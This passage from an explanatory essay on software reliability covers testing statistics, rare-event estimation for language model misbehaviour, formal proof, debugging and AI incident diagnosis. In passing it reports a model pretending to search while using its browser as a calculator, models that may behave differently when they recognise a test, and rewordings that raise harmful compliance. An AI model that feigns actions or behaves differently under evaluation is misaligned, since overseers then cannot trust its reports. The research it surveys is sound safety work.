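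An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detector misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the overall target even though the detector misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Testing each group against the target separately would reveal the difference, but it requires a full set of tests for each group.

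Profiles also change after release. If the shop's network becomes faulty during 5 percent of orders instead of 1 percent, the failure rate rises from 0.2 to 1 percent with no change to the code. Re-weighting can correct for this if the testers covered faulty networks and someone notices the change. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes giving every test result an expiry date and a record of the exact configuration and components it depends on. A change would then invalidate only the results that depend on what changed. The proposal is untested, and Srivastava does not claim that it leads to better decisions.

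### Repeated tests and unreliable judges

Testers often produce large numbers of tests by varying a few. Suppose they make 3,000 test orders from 100 recorded ones, with 30 small variations of each. If the variations of each order always pass or fail together, the 3,000 tests give only as much evidence as 100, and the bound on the failure rate is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Tests can also be too separate, because testers who restart the program before every order will never find a fault that needs weeks of accumulated data.

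The test oracle, which judges the answers, also limits the claim. If it misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, more tests will not reveal it. People are often the best judges, but at a minute per answer, 3 million tests would take one person about 25 working years. An automatic judge is faster, but one that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 answers would raise 3,000 of them in those tests. If the true failure rate is one in a million, testers would have to find about three real failures among the 3,000 false alarms.

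Ron and colleagues found that even an ordinary program can be hard to judge. They compared each agent's answers with those of a reference program. The specification left open how to measure an angle, and two mathematically equivalent methods gave different answers in borderline cases because of the rounding rule. The reference program used one method, so versions that used the other counted as wrong. Littlewood and Strigini expected such doubts about the oracle and the test equipment to matter more as computing became cheaper, because the number of tests would no longer be the main limit.

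### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Even rare failures can happen often in language models because so many people use them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, something that happens once in a million messages would happen more than 2,500 times a day.

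In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse such requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words, it complied at least once with 74 percent of them.

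To avoid so many repetitions, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal calculations so that harmful answers become common, then correct for the alteration. If p is the original model's probability of giving a certain answer and q is the altered model's, each harmful answer counts as

p / q

Suppose a tenth of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model would contain about 50 harmful ones. Each counts as a thousandth, so the estimated rate for the original model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Plain sampling would need 10,000 answers to expect one harmful answer. In the paper's tests, the method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

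The estimates depended heavily on wording. One model, Phi-4, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request for ways to spread xenophobia. For the most successful of 25 ordinary rewordings, the chance was 19 percent. An accurate figure for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave with real users, who phrase things in many ways. Angell and colleagues also used another model to judge which answers were harmful, and they note that such models make mistakes.

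Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. As the model writes, their software periodically groups the unfinished answers, using signs inside the model of where each one is heading. It makes extra copies of the rare, promising answers and drops some of the common ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. A poor grouping makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate. Plain sampling may take about a million samples to estimate a probability of one in 100,000.

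*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied still rarer events, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, in very small models. Methods that search for an input that triggers the event often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Like a run of tests with no failures, this does not mean that the event is impossible. The paper's own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily.

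These methods estimate rare answers to given inputs, or rare outputs over a stated set of inputs. A developer also wants to know how bad the worst request will be among many more than anyone has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability of a bad answer for each of, say, 1,000 requests, and extrapolate from the ten highest. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. They found that for large n it roughly follows

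−ln(−ln Q(n)) = a + b ln n

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. In other words, the logarithm of Q shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. If the worst request in 100 typically has a 0.1 percent chance of a bad answer and the worst in 1,000 has 1 percent, the formula predicts about 5 percent for the worst in 10,000 and 13 percent for the worst in 100,000.

Like a reliability growth model, this method extends a curve beyond the data, but Jones and colleagues could check it against larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested the method on samples up to 1,000 times larger than the originals, so its accuracy for billions of requests is unknown. They also assumed that future requests would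 resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful when people are looking for a wording that works.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI draws tests from the operational profile. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often each will occur, and the researchers compare the forecasts with the rates after release. Where a rate had changed by at least half from the previous model, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But many rates hardly changed, and overall the forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one.

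The worst forecast was off by a factor of 21. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test set-up and production, and much less to changes in what users asked. Usage does shift, however, and misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently from how it would in real use.

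Tests in a perfect copy of production can still miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have less than a 10 percent chance of including it.

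## What mathematical proof can and cannot rule out

Unlike a set of tests, a mathematical proof can cover even an input that would cause a failure once in 10 million uses. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram uses very small programs to show how misleading a run of successful tests can be.

### Machines that almost add one

The programs are Turing machines, simplified computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. Each has a tape divided into cells that hold a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The head is always in one of a few states. For each combination of state and digit, a rule determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Wolfram writes a number on the tape in binary, starts the head at the right-hand end and reads the result when the head moves past that end.

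One three-state machine seems to add one to any number until it is given 7, when it returns 9 instead of 8. Its head moves left to carry a digit, as a person would on paper, and should then return without changing any digits. When the number ends in 111 in binary, the head makes extra moves and overwrites some of the digits. Another three-state machine is correct up to 14 but returns 20 for 15, and a four-state machine is correct up to 62 but returns 72 for 63. Someone who tested the four-state machine on each number in order, starting from zero, would see 63 correct answers and no sign that the next would be wrong.

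Random tests would do better in some of these cases. The machine that fails at 15 also fails at every sixteenth number after that, so 100 numbers drawn at random from a large range would expose it 99.8 percent of the time. But Wolfram argues that failures can be as rare as one likes. In arithmetic, for example, primes that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1 until the count reaches the 23,338,590,792nd prime, when the remainder-1 primes take the lead.

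### A proof for every number

Seventeen two-state machines add one correctly every time. In the first state of one such machine, the head changes each 1 to a 0 and moves left. When it reaches a 0, it changes the 0 to a 1, switches to the second state and moves right. In the second state, it changes nothing and keeps moving right until it passes the end. An empty cell counts as 0.

Every binary number ends in a 0 followed by some number of ones, m, which may be zero. (If the number is all ones, the 0 is the empty cell in front.) To add one, the machine has to turn this ending into a 1 followed by m zeros, as when 0111, or 7, becomes 1000, or 8. An engineer can prove that it always does so by *induction*, which takes two steps:

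1. If m is 0, the last digit is a 0. The head changes it to a 1, moves right and stops, which is correct.
2. Suppose the machine is correct for endings with m ones, and give it one with m + 1. The head changes the last 1 to a 0 and moves left. It is still in its first state and now faces a 0 followed by m ones, which by assumption it handles correctly. On its way out it passes the final 0 without changing it, so the result is a 1 followed by m + 1 zeros.

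The first step covers m = 0, and the second extends this to m = 1, then to m = 2, and so on without end, so two short arguments replace infinitely many tests. The same proof fails for the machine that outputs 9 when given 7, because its head changes digits on the way back.

### Why no checker works for every program

Wolfram had software search for such proofs automatically. The search never succeeds for a faulty machine, because the statement to be proved is false. But during a long search, an engineer cannot tell whether the program is wrong or the proof is hard to find, and no tool can determine which in every case.

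Turing proved that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This is now called the *halting problem*. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the result. If the result is "it stops", the program runs for ever, and if the result is "it runs for ever", the program stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

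In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what programs compute, except trivial ones that have the same answer for all programs. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program adds one to every number. To find out whether a program P stops, an engineer could write a new program that runs P, discards the result and then adds one to its own input. The new program adds one to every number exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

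These theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. They still allow tools that sometimes return "don't know", and programmers can respond by writing something simpler. Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one, since the checker only has to confirm each step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists large proofs that people have completed with one such checker, Rocq, including one for CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language.

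### Are useful programs unpredictable?

Wolfram goes further than Turing and Rice. He thinks that almost any program whose behaviour is not obviously simple is *computationally irreducible*, meaning that in general the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. He argues that useful programs must be partly irreducible, because if people could foresee everything a program would do, they would not need to run it. He concludes that a complete proof of correctness is essentially incompatible with a program doing anything "computationally significant".

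It is possible to know that every answer a program gives will be right without knowing what the answers will be. A programmer can prove that a sorting program always returns exactly the names it was given, sorted alphabetically, and still have to run it to learn which name comes first on tomorrow's list.

One of Wolfram's examples is a row of coloured cells that all change at once according to their neighbours' colours. It is supposed to turn a block of n cells into a block of 2n. The time it takes to settle seems to vary randomly, yet Wolfram proves that it always settles on the right answer, because the edge of the pattern can only stay still or move inwards, and nothing inside the pattern can permanently stop the edge too early. For a similar-looking rule, he has tested inputs up to 100,000 and found neither a failure nor a proof.

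Wolfram accepts that irreducible programs have some predictable properties, so the disagreement is about how often these include the properties people want. CompCert and seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor), are both useful and have proofs that they meet their specifications. They suggest that the predictable properties often include the desired ones when programmers design for this. Wolfram mostly finds his surprises by searching through all possible rules, while programmers usually have a reason to think their code will work, and a proof can start from that reason. His claim is more persuasive for trained neural networks, which nobody designed step by step.

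### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, used this case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to argue that a proof of correctness establishes less than its name suggests. It shows only that one description, the program, matches another, the specification. If the specification doesn't account for the moon, a program can match it perfectly and still report an attack when the moon rises.

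Smith argued that every program depends on a simplified model of the world, and that logic cannot establish how well the model fits. In Jackson's lift, an engineer can prove when the software turns off the motor, but can find out how far the car coasts only by measuring it.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that nobody can prove how a running program will perform. He reasoned that theorems are about abstract objects, but a running program is a physical process, and only experience can show how physical things behave.

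In a letter to the journal that published the article, ten computer scientists protested that Fetzer had misunderstood their field, which did not claim to guarantee the behaviour of hardware. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic. They thought specialists knew the limits of verification but had let the public expect more.

Fetzer's premise is sound, but it applies equally to the calculations behind a bridge, and engineers trust those calculations because they have tested steel. The practical value of a proof depends on how often its assumptions turn out to be false.

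### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such false assumptions in three research systems that keep copies of data on several machines. They read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with repeated messages, reordered messages and disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

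| Where the bugs were | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The verified protocol itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chapar had much the same defect as the shop's payment program. Its servers sent each other updates by a method that can deliver a message twice, and they applied the duplicates, so an old value could overwrite a newer one. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

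One Verdi crash occurred in code generated from the verified part, whose proof did not cover memory use. A function on the leading server ran out of a type of working memory when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up.

IronFleet handled repeated requests correctly, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this handling by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had not set out to prove protection against repeated requests.

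The researchers searched the three verified prototypes for more than eight months and found no mistakes in their protocols, the rules by which the machines agree on their data. In a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the totals are not comparable, but the result suggests that proof works well for the part it covers. Three prototypes are too few to show how common the other bugs are in verified software generally.

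Fonseca and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of those bugs were in CompCert, all outside what its proof covered.

### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Most software projects long went without proof because it took too much work. Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of C per person per year. The proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as its code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

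Language models have changed this quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic and the company Theorem did the work in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

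The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. The researchers turned each test into a statement about all inputs, Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq checked it. There are more possible inputs under 64 MB than a number with 150 million digits could count, so no amount of fuzzing could establish the same thing. The proofs have definite limits:

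| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the libraries | 239 test programs | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors and failed built-in checks | Wrong answers that set off none of these |
| Computer | A model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, with fixed memory and one task at a time | Simultaneous tasks, code loaded separately at run time, faulty hardware |

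The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude repaired some libraries before proving them, but it could not prove every target.

The few weeks and the 20 person-years are not directly comparable, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, while these proofs show only that the test programs do not crash. The shop's payment program could be proved crash-free and still charge customers twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such mistakes rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

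Most desktop computers and servers do not use RISC-V processors either. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a similar proof for a complete program on x86 processors, which are much more common but harder to model.

Claude proved stronger properties in two other cases. One proof shows that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. The other covers a new interpreter (a program that runs code directly) for part of the Python language. That proof could not compare the specification with anything outside it, so the researchers tested whether it matched real Python by running more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases. According to OpenNET, the remaining differences, up to about 850, were all in known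 borderline cases.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification takes a larger share of the work. Their company sells verification services, but the bugs in IronFleet and Chapar support their claim.

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read and reuse it, and that nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs about programs. Nobody will read the roughly 180 million lines that Claude wrote. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that nobody needs to, because the proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid step, whoever or whatever wrote it.

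The software around a proof checker can still fail. IronFleet's build tool ignored prover crashes and reported success, even for a program that contained a deliberately false claim. Fonseca and colleagues therefore recommend testing verification tools with proofs that should fail.

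## Finding and fixing the cause of a failure

When a fault gets past both tests and proofs, engineers have to work back to it from the failure it causes. They notice the failure, reproduce it, narrow down the cause, change the code and check the change. A complex environment can hinder each of these steps.

### Noticing and reproducing a failure

Engineers need some sign of a failure while the evidence still exists. The shop's customers may not discover a double charge until their monthly statements arrive, and by then the shop may have deleted that night's logs. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar obstacles to investigating incidents at Meta, the owner of Facebook. It also warns engineers not to confuse a search that times out with one that finds nothing. An engineer who confuses the two may rule out the real cause.

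Overlapping failures are hard to tell apart. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about sixty faults an hour into three online applications. Depending on the application, 39 to 76 percent of the alerts could have come from more than one of the faults active at the time.

To reproduce a failure, engineers need the same inputs, the same internal state and often the same timing. If an engineer at the shop resends a customer's order on a healthy network, the program correctly makes one charge. She can't recreate the failure until she knows that a message was repeated.

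In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray tried to count how many software faults disappear when a program tries again. He worked for Tandem, whose computers ran important programs in pairs. When one copy detected an error, it stopped, and the other copy retried the operation. Gray examined the error logs of several dozen systems' spoolers, the programs that queue documents for printing, and found 132 software faults, only one of which also stopped the second copy.

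Gray called a fault that fails again on retry a *Bohrbug*, after the solid atom of Niels Bohr's physics, and one that goes away when someone looks for it a *Heisenbug*. He reasoned that testing and early use remove most Bohrbugs. The remaining faults need unusual conditions, such as full storage or two tasks running in an unlucky order, which have usually changed by the time of the retry. This helps users, because a simple retry hides the fault from them, but an engineer who repeats the failed operation to study it would see nothing wrong 99 percent of the time.

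The count covers a single program from one manufacturer. Gray also cites a study of an IBM operating system in which recovery routines kept the system running in 76 percent of cases, a much lower success rate. Most of the failures in the Toronto study were repeatable, but developers had explained every failure in that study, and they seldom explain one they cannot reproduce. Heisenbugs are therefore probably more common in production than in bug reports.

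### When measurement hides the bug

Engineers often add log messages to see what a program is doing, but this can change the timing on which a failure depends. Suppose the shop repairs its payment program so that it checks whether it has already charged an order, then adds the charge one millisecond later. If a second copy of the message arrives half a millisecond after the first, the program checks again before it has added the first charge, and the customer still pays twice.

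To investigate, an engineer makes the program write a log message before each check. A write takes two milliseconds, and only one task can write at a time. The first copy's charge is on the list after three milliseconds, but the second copy cannot check the list until after four, so it finds the charge and stops. The double charges end while the log message is in place and return when the engineer removes it.

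Debugging tools can also hide faults unrelated to timing. *CMPSCI 691ST* (Uppal, 2011) gives the example of a debug mode that clears memory before the program starts. A program that mistakenly reads leftover data may then work in debug mode but fail for customers.

### Recording a failure and replaying it

Engineers don't have to wait for a failure to recur if they have recorded it. A program's behaviour depends on its starting state and on outside inputs, such as messages, clock readings and the order in which its tasks take turns. A *record-and-replay* tool saves all of this and later feeds it back to the program at the same points. The program then repeats the failure exactly, and engineers can slow it down or examine its memory without changing the outcome.

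The recorder has to be running when the failure happens, so it matters how much it slows the program. Robert O'Callahan and others developed a recorder called rr at the browser maker Mozilla. Programs that do little in parallel usually take less than twice as long to run under rr. Programs that use many processor cores slow down much more, because rr runs only one task at a time. Running one task at a time also prevents some timing faults from occurring, so rr has a "chaos mode" that varies the order of tasks to trigger them.

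A server that receives 1,000 10-kilobyte requests a second would also produce 864 gigabytes of recordings a day. The shop's recordings would include card details. A recording of one program does not capture what the programs around it were doing. Meta replays saved requests and responses to compare versions of its diagnostic software. According to Ghosh and colleagues, replaying them cannot reproduce live permission checks, limits on the number of requests or the timing between systems.

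### Narrowing down the cause by removing parts

Even when engineers can reproduce a failure, the input that triggers it may contain thousands of irrelevant details. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed *delta debugging*, an automatic method that removes parts of the input and tests whether the program still fails.

Suppose the shop's accounting program crashes on a file of eight orders, and order 6 alone is responsible because it contains an unusual character. The method starts by testing each half of the file:

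1. With orders 1 to 4, the program works.
2. With orders 5 to 8, it crashes, so the method discards orders 1 to 4.
3. With orders 5 and 6, it crashes, so the method discards orders 7 and 8.
4. With order 5, it works.
5. With order 6, it crashes, and the search is over.

At this rate, a file of 1,024 orders would take at most 20 tests.

Now suppose the program crashes only when orders 3 and 6 are both in the file, because they have the same order number. Neither half of the file contains both, so the method has to try smaller pieces and then leave out one piece at a time:

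| Test | Orders in the file | Result | What the method does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–4; 5–8 | Both work | Cuts the file into quarters |
| 3–6 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | All work | Leaves out one quarter at a time |
| 7 | 3–8 | Crashes | Discards 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Works | Keeps 5 and 6 |
| 9 | 3–6 | Crashes | Discards 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | All work | Leaves out one order at a time |
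| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | Works | Keeps 3 |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Crashes | Discards 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | Crashes | Discards 5 and stops |

That is 16 tests, although there are 256 ways to choose orders from the file. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002), Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt applied the method to a crash in the Mozilla browser. In 139 tests, it reduced 95 user actions to three and an 896-line web page to one line.

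The method needs a test that gives the same clear result every time. Suppose order 6 crashes the program in only one run out of ten. The five-test search contains three tests that should crash, and the chance that all three crash is one in 1,000. When a group containing order 6 happens to run without crashing, the method keeps orders it could have discarded, and it may finish with most of the file. Running each test 29 times brings each test's chance of missing the crash below 5 percent, and rarer failures need many more runs. An unrelated crash does more harm, because it can make the method discard the orders that matter.

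Delta debugging also varies only what the engineer gives it. If the crash happens only with both order 6 and a full disk, and the disk stays full throughout, the method identifies only order 6. The engineer may then fix how the program handles that order without learning that the full disk was also necessary for the crash.

### Repairs that cause new failures

To repair a program safely, engineers need to know what else depends on the code they are changing. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined repairs to four large operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD. Between 14.8 and 24.4 percent of the sampled repairs to released versions were wrong and affected users. Among repairs to faults involving simultaneous tasks, 39 percent were wrong. In 27 percent of the wrong repairs, the programmer had never worked on the affected files, which fits Naur's argument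 that newcomers can't learn from a program's text how to change it well.

A repair can be riskier than the fault it removes. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM estimated that about a third of the faults in the products he examined would each cause a problem only once in roughly 5,000 years of use on a single machine. Most of the benefit of repairs came from removing a few frequent faults, which customers met early in a product's life. Adams concluded that, for most faults found later, the typical customer would do better to install a repair after a problem occurred than to install every repair in advance.

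Suppose 10,000 customers each run a program with one of these 5,000-year faults. The manufacturer hears of about two failures a year and writes a repair. But each customer has only a 0.2 percent chance of experiencing a failure from that fault in ten years. If the repair has a 1 percent chance of causing a new failure, installing it is five times as risky as leaving the program alone.

Gray found the same problem at Tandem. Maintenance caused about a third of outages, not counting those from new products' early troubles, so customers seemed better off leaving their systems alone. But many outages came from known bugs whose fixes customers had not yet installed. He summed up the conflicting advice as "never change it and change it ASAP!" A Tandem study recommended installing a software fix early only if the bug was causing outages, and otherwise waiting for the next major release and testing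 it carefully.

This advice does not apply to security flaws. Adams's calculation assumes that rare conditions stay rare, but an attacker who knows about a flaw can create those conditions deliberately. Customers also cannot always delay a repair for a problem that is already causing trouble. The July change that later brought down Microsoft's email service was a repair of this kind.

To check a repair, engineers should recreate the original conditions and see whether the failure still occurs. If they never managed to reproduce it, they can only wait to see whether it returns. Suppose double charges happened at random about once a month. Even if the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing no double charges would be 37 percent over one month and 5 percent over three. After three months, the network may also have changed, and the shop would not know whether the repair or the network change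 had ended the double charges.

### The dispute over root causes

After an outage, a company usually writes a report that names a root cause. Cook considers this practice fundamentally wrong. He thinks that several factors have to combine to cause a failure, and that people single one out because they want something or someone to blame. Investigators also know the outcome, so the warning signs look clearer to them than they did to the people on duty.

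At least three things contributed to the shop's double charge. The network lost a confirmation, the website sent the message again, and the payment program did not check for repeats. A report could list any of them as the cause.

An engineer can accept Cook's point and still ask which contributor to remove. If a failure needs three conditions together, removing any one prevents it from happening again in the same way. The shop cannot stop networks from losing messages, and it would lose sales if its website never retried. But the shop can make the payment program recognise repeated messages, which also protects customers from duplicates that arise for other reasons. In this practical sense, the root cause is the contributor most worth removing, and people may choose different ones because each fix has different drawbacks for them.

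Cook's objection is stronger when an investigation stops at one contributor. Removing the locking defect prevents a repeat of Microsoft's November outage, but it does not repair the barriers that failed to keep the damage within one region. Damage from another defect could still spread past them.

Some failures come from interacting causes rather than a single broken part. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) created a metastable failure in a hotel booking program. The program's parts waited only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retried up to 30 times, while 3,000 requests arrived each second. A brief shortage of processor time then made every request late, and the retries kept the system overloaded. Longer waits, fewer retries or more capacity could each have helped. Clark and colleagues gave this and other metastable failures to AI agents, and no agent identified both interacting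 causes.

### How well AI systems diagnose incidents

The agents did better on simpler failures, and AI diagnosis has improved quickly. In January 2025, the best agent on Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) found the correct cause in 11.34 percent of 335 failures from three business systems. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 90 cases from eight public collections. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the model GPT-6.1 Sol, ranked a true cause first in 87 percent of them, compared with 38.9 percent for the best statistical method. The 11.34 and 87 percent scores are not directly comparable, because agents in the 2026 test only had to name the faulty component, while those in OpenRCA may also have to say what went wrong and when.

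One of the 90 cases shows why finding the cause is difficult. A shopping site's inventory service became unreachable, so requests from the shopping-cart service failed. The cart service reported many errors, while the inventory service reported none because no requests reached it. Two agents that followed steps fixed by their designers wrongly identified the cart service as the cause. Codex compared measurements from before and during the failure and found that the cart's connections to the inventory service began to fail just as that service stopped handling requests. It correctly identified the inventory service. On three mid-range models, agents and simple programs that left the investigation to the model scored 65 to 77 percent on average, while those with prescribed steps scored 16 to 53 percent.

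However, Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several faults, cases with no visible evidence and cases in which the system was already behaving abnormally. Real incidents often have these features. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven leading models could find every cause in 500 cases. On average, they did so in 20.7 percent of cases. They named at least one faulty service in 76.0 percent of cases, but connected such a service to the symptoms by a verified chain of events in only 61.5 percent of cases.

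A correct diagnosis without supporting evidence is less useful in production, where there is no known answer to check it against. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), Wang, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering enough evidence to confirm it in 33.1 percent of cases on one system and 29.4 percent on another. An engineer would have had to finish the investigation to know whether to trust the diagnosis.

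The scores also depend on what the test's designers count as a cause. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives agents records of 59 incidents and awards nothing if they miss any cause on the official list. Agents lose points for naming anything else, even the tool the testers used to set off the failure. The best model scored 47 percent in May 2026. By late November the top score was 56.2 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

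Agents that work on a running system also face unrelated disturbances. When Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless ones, such as a program that restarted by itself, every agent's diagnostic accuracy fell by 2 to 11 percentage points. The agents tended to pursue the first abnormal thing they found. When the researchers made a disk return occasional errors, two agents blamed the application in every run and never suggested examining the disk. Agents still fixed 22 to 62 percent of the failures they had diagnosed wrongly, sometimes by trying standard remedies until one worked. Such a remedy can restore service but leave engineers wrong about the cause.

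Tian and colleagues set an even harder test, with about six faults active at a time, each lasting 4 to 12 minutes. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults before they ended. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts correctly and locating faults. A program that followed fixed rules and used no language model came second with 33.5. The researchers deliberately made faults far more frequent than in a normal working hour. They also spent less than $8 on each run, so stronger models might do better.

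Knowledge of the particular system makes its failures much easier to diagnose. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) gave a model failures from one installation of a system, along with the correct answers, and had it write rules for telling similar faults apart. On a second installation of the same system, these rules raised the share of cases that an agent using GPT-5.2 solved completely from 14.1 to 35.9 percent. Rules that a model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements raised it to 19.2 percent. A company would need a good record of past incidents to produce rules like the first set, and would have to update the rules as the system changed.

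Meta's agent, Diviner, has helped with several thousand real incidents, and people still decide what to repair. Among incidents with enough reviewed evidence to score, it found the exact cause in 45 percent and gave a useful lead in 60 percent. Where Meta's engineers had written diagnostic instructions for their own services, incidents took about 52 percent less time to bring under control with Diviner's help, compared with at most 10 percent less elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues did not assign incidents to Diviner at random, so differences in the incidents or the staff may explain part of the gap. The agent did worst on failures caused by experimental features, finding the exact cause in 25 percent. The researchers attribute this partly to missing data, because the agent needs a record of which users received a feature and when.

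## Learned software on roads and in hospitals

Once engineers find the fault in ordinary code, they can change the lines responsible. A trained model usually has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from weights fitted to examples during training.

A model makes more errors when the data it receives in use differs from the data developers used to train or test it. This difference, called *distribution shift*, causes the same kind of failure as a false assumption about the environment in hand-written code. But an engineer cannot look up the model's assumption, because it consists of whatever the training data happened to contain.

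### How an average hides a rare situation

Training usually reduces the average error over all examples, so a situation that makes up 1 percent of them has little influence on the result. Suppose a model in a driverless car judges whether the lane ahead is open, and its developers compare an old version with a new one:

| | Right on open road | Right at roadworks | Average if 1% of scenes are roadworks | Average if 20% are |
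|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 99.5% | 60% | 99.1% | 91.6% |
| New version | 99.9% | 30% | 99.2% | 85.9% |

Developers who looked only at average accuracy on their usual roads would release the new version, although it is wrong at 70 percent of roadworks, up from 40 percent. If the cars then moved to a city with far more roadworks, average accuracy would fall to 85.9 percent with no change to the model.

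Re-weighting the results would correct the average for the new city, but it does not help when the same sight calls for a different response. A green light normally means go, but not when a police officer in the junction is holding traffic back. A model that learned only from junctions without officers may recognise the light correctly and still drive on.

### How many miles are enough

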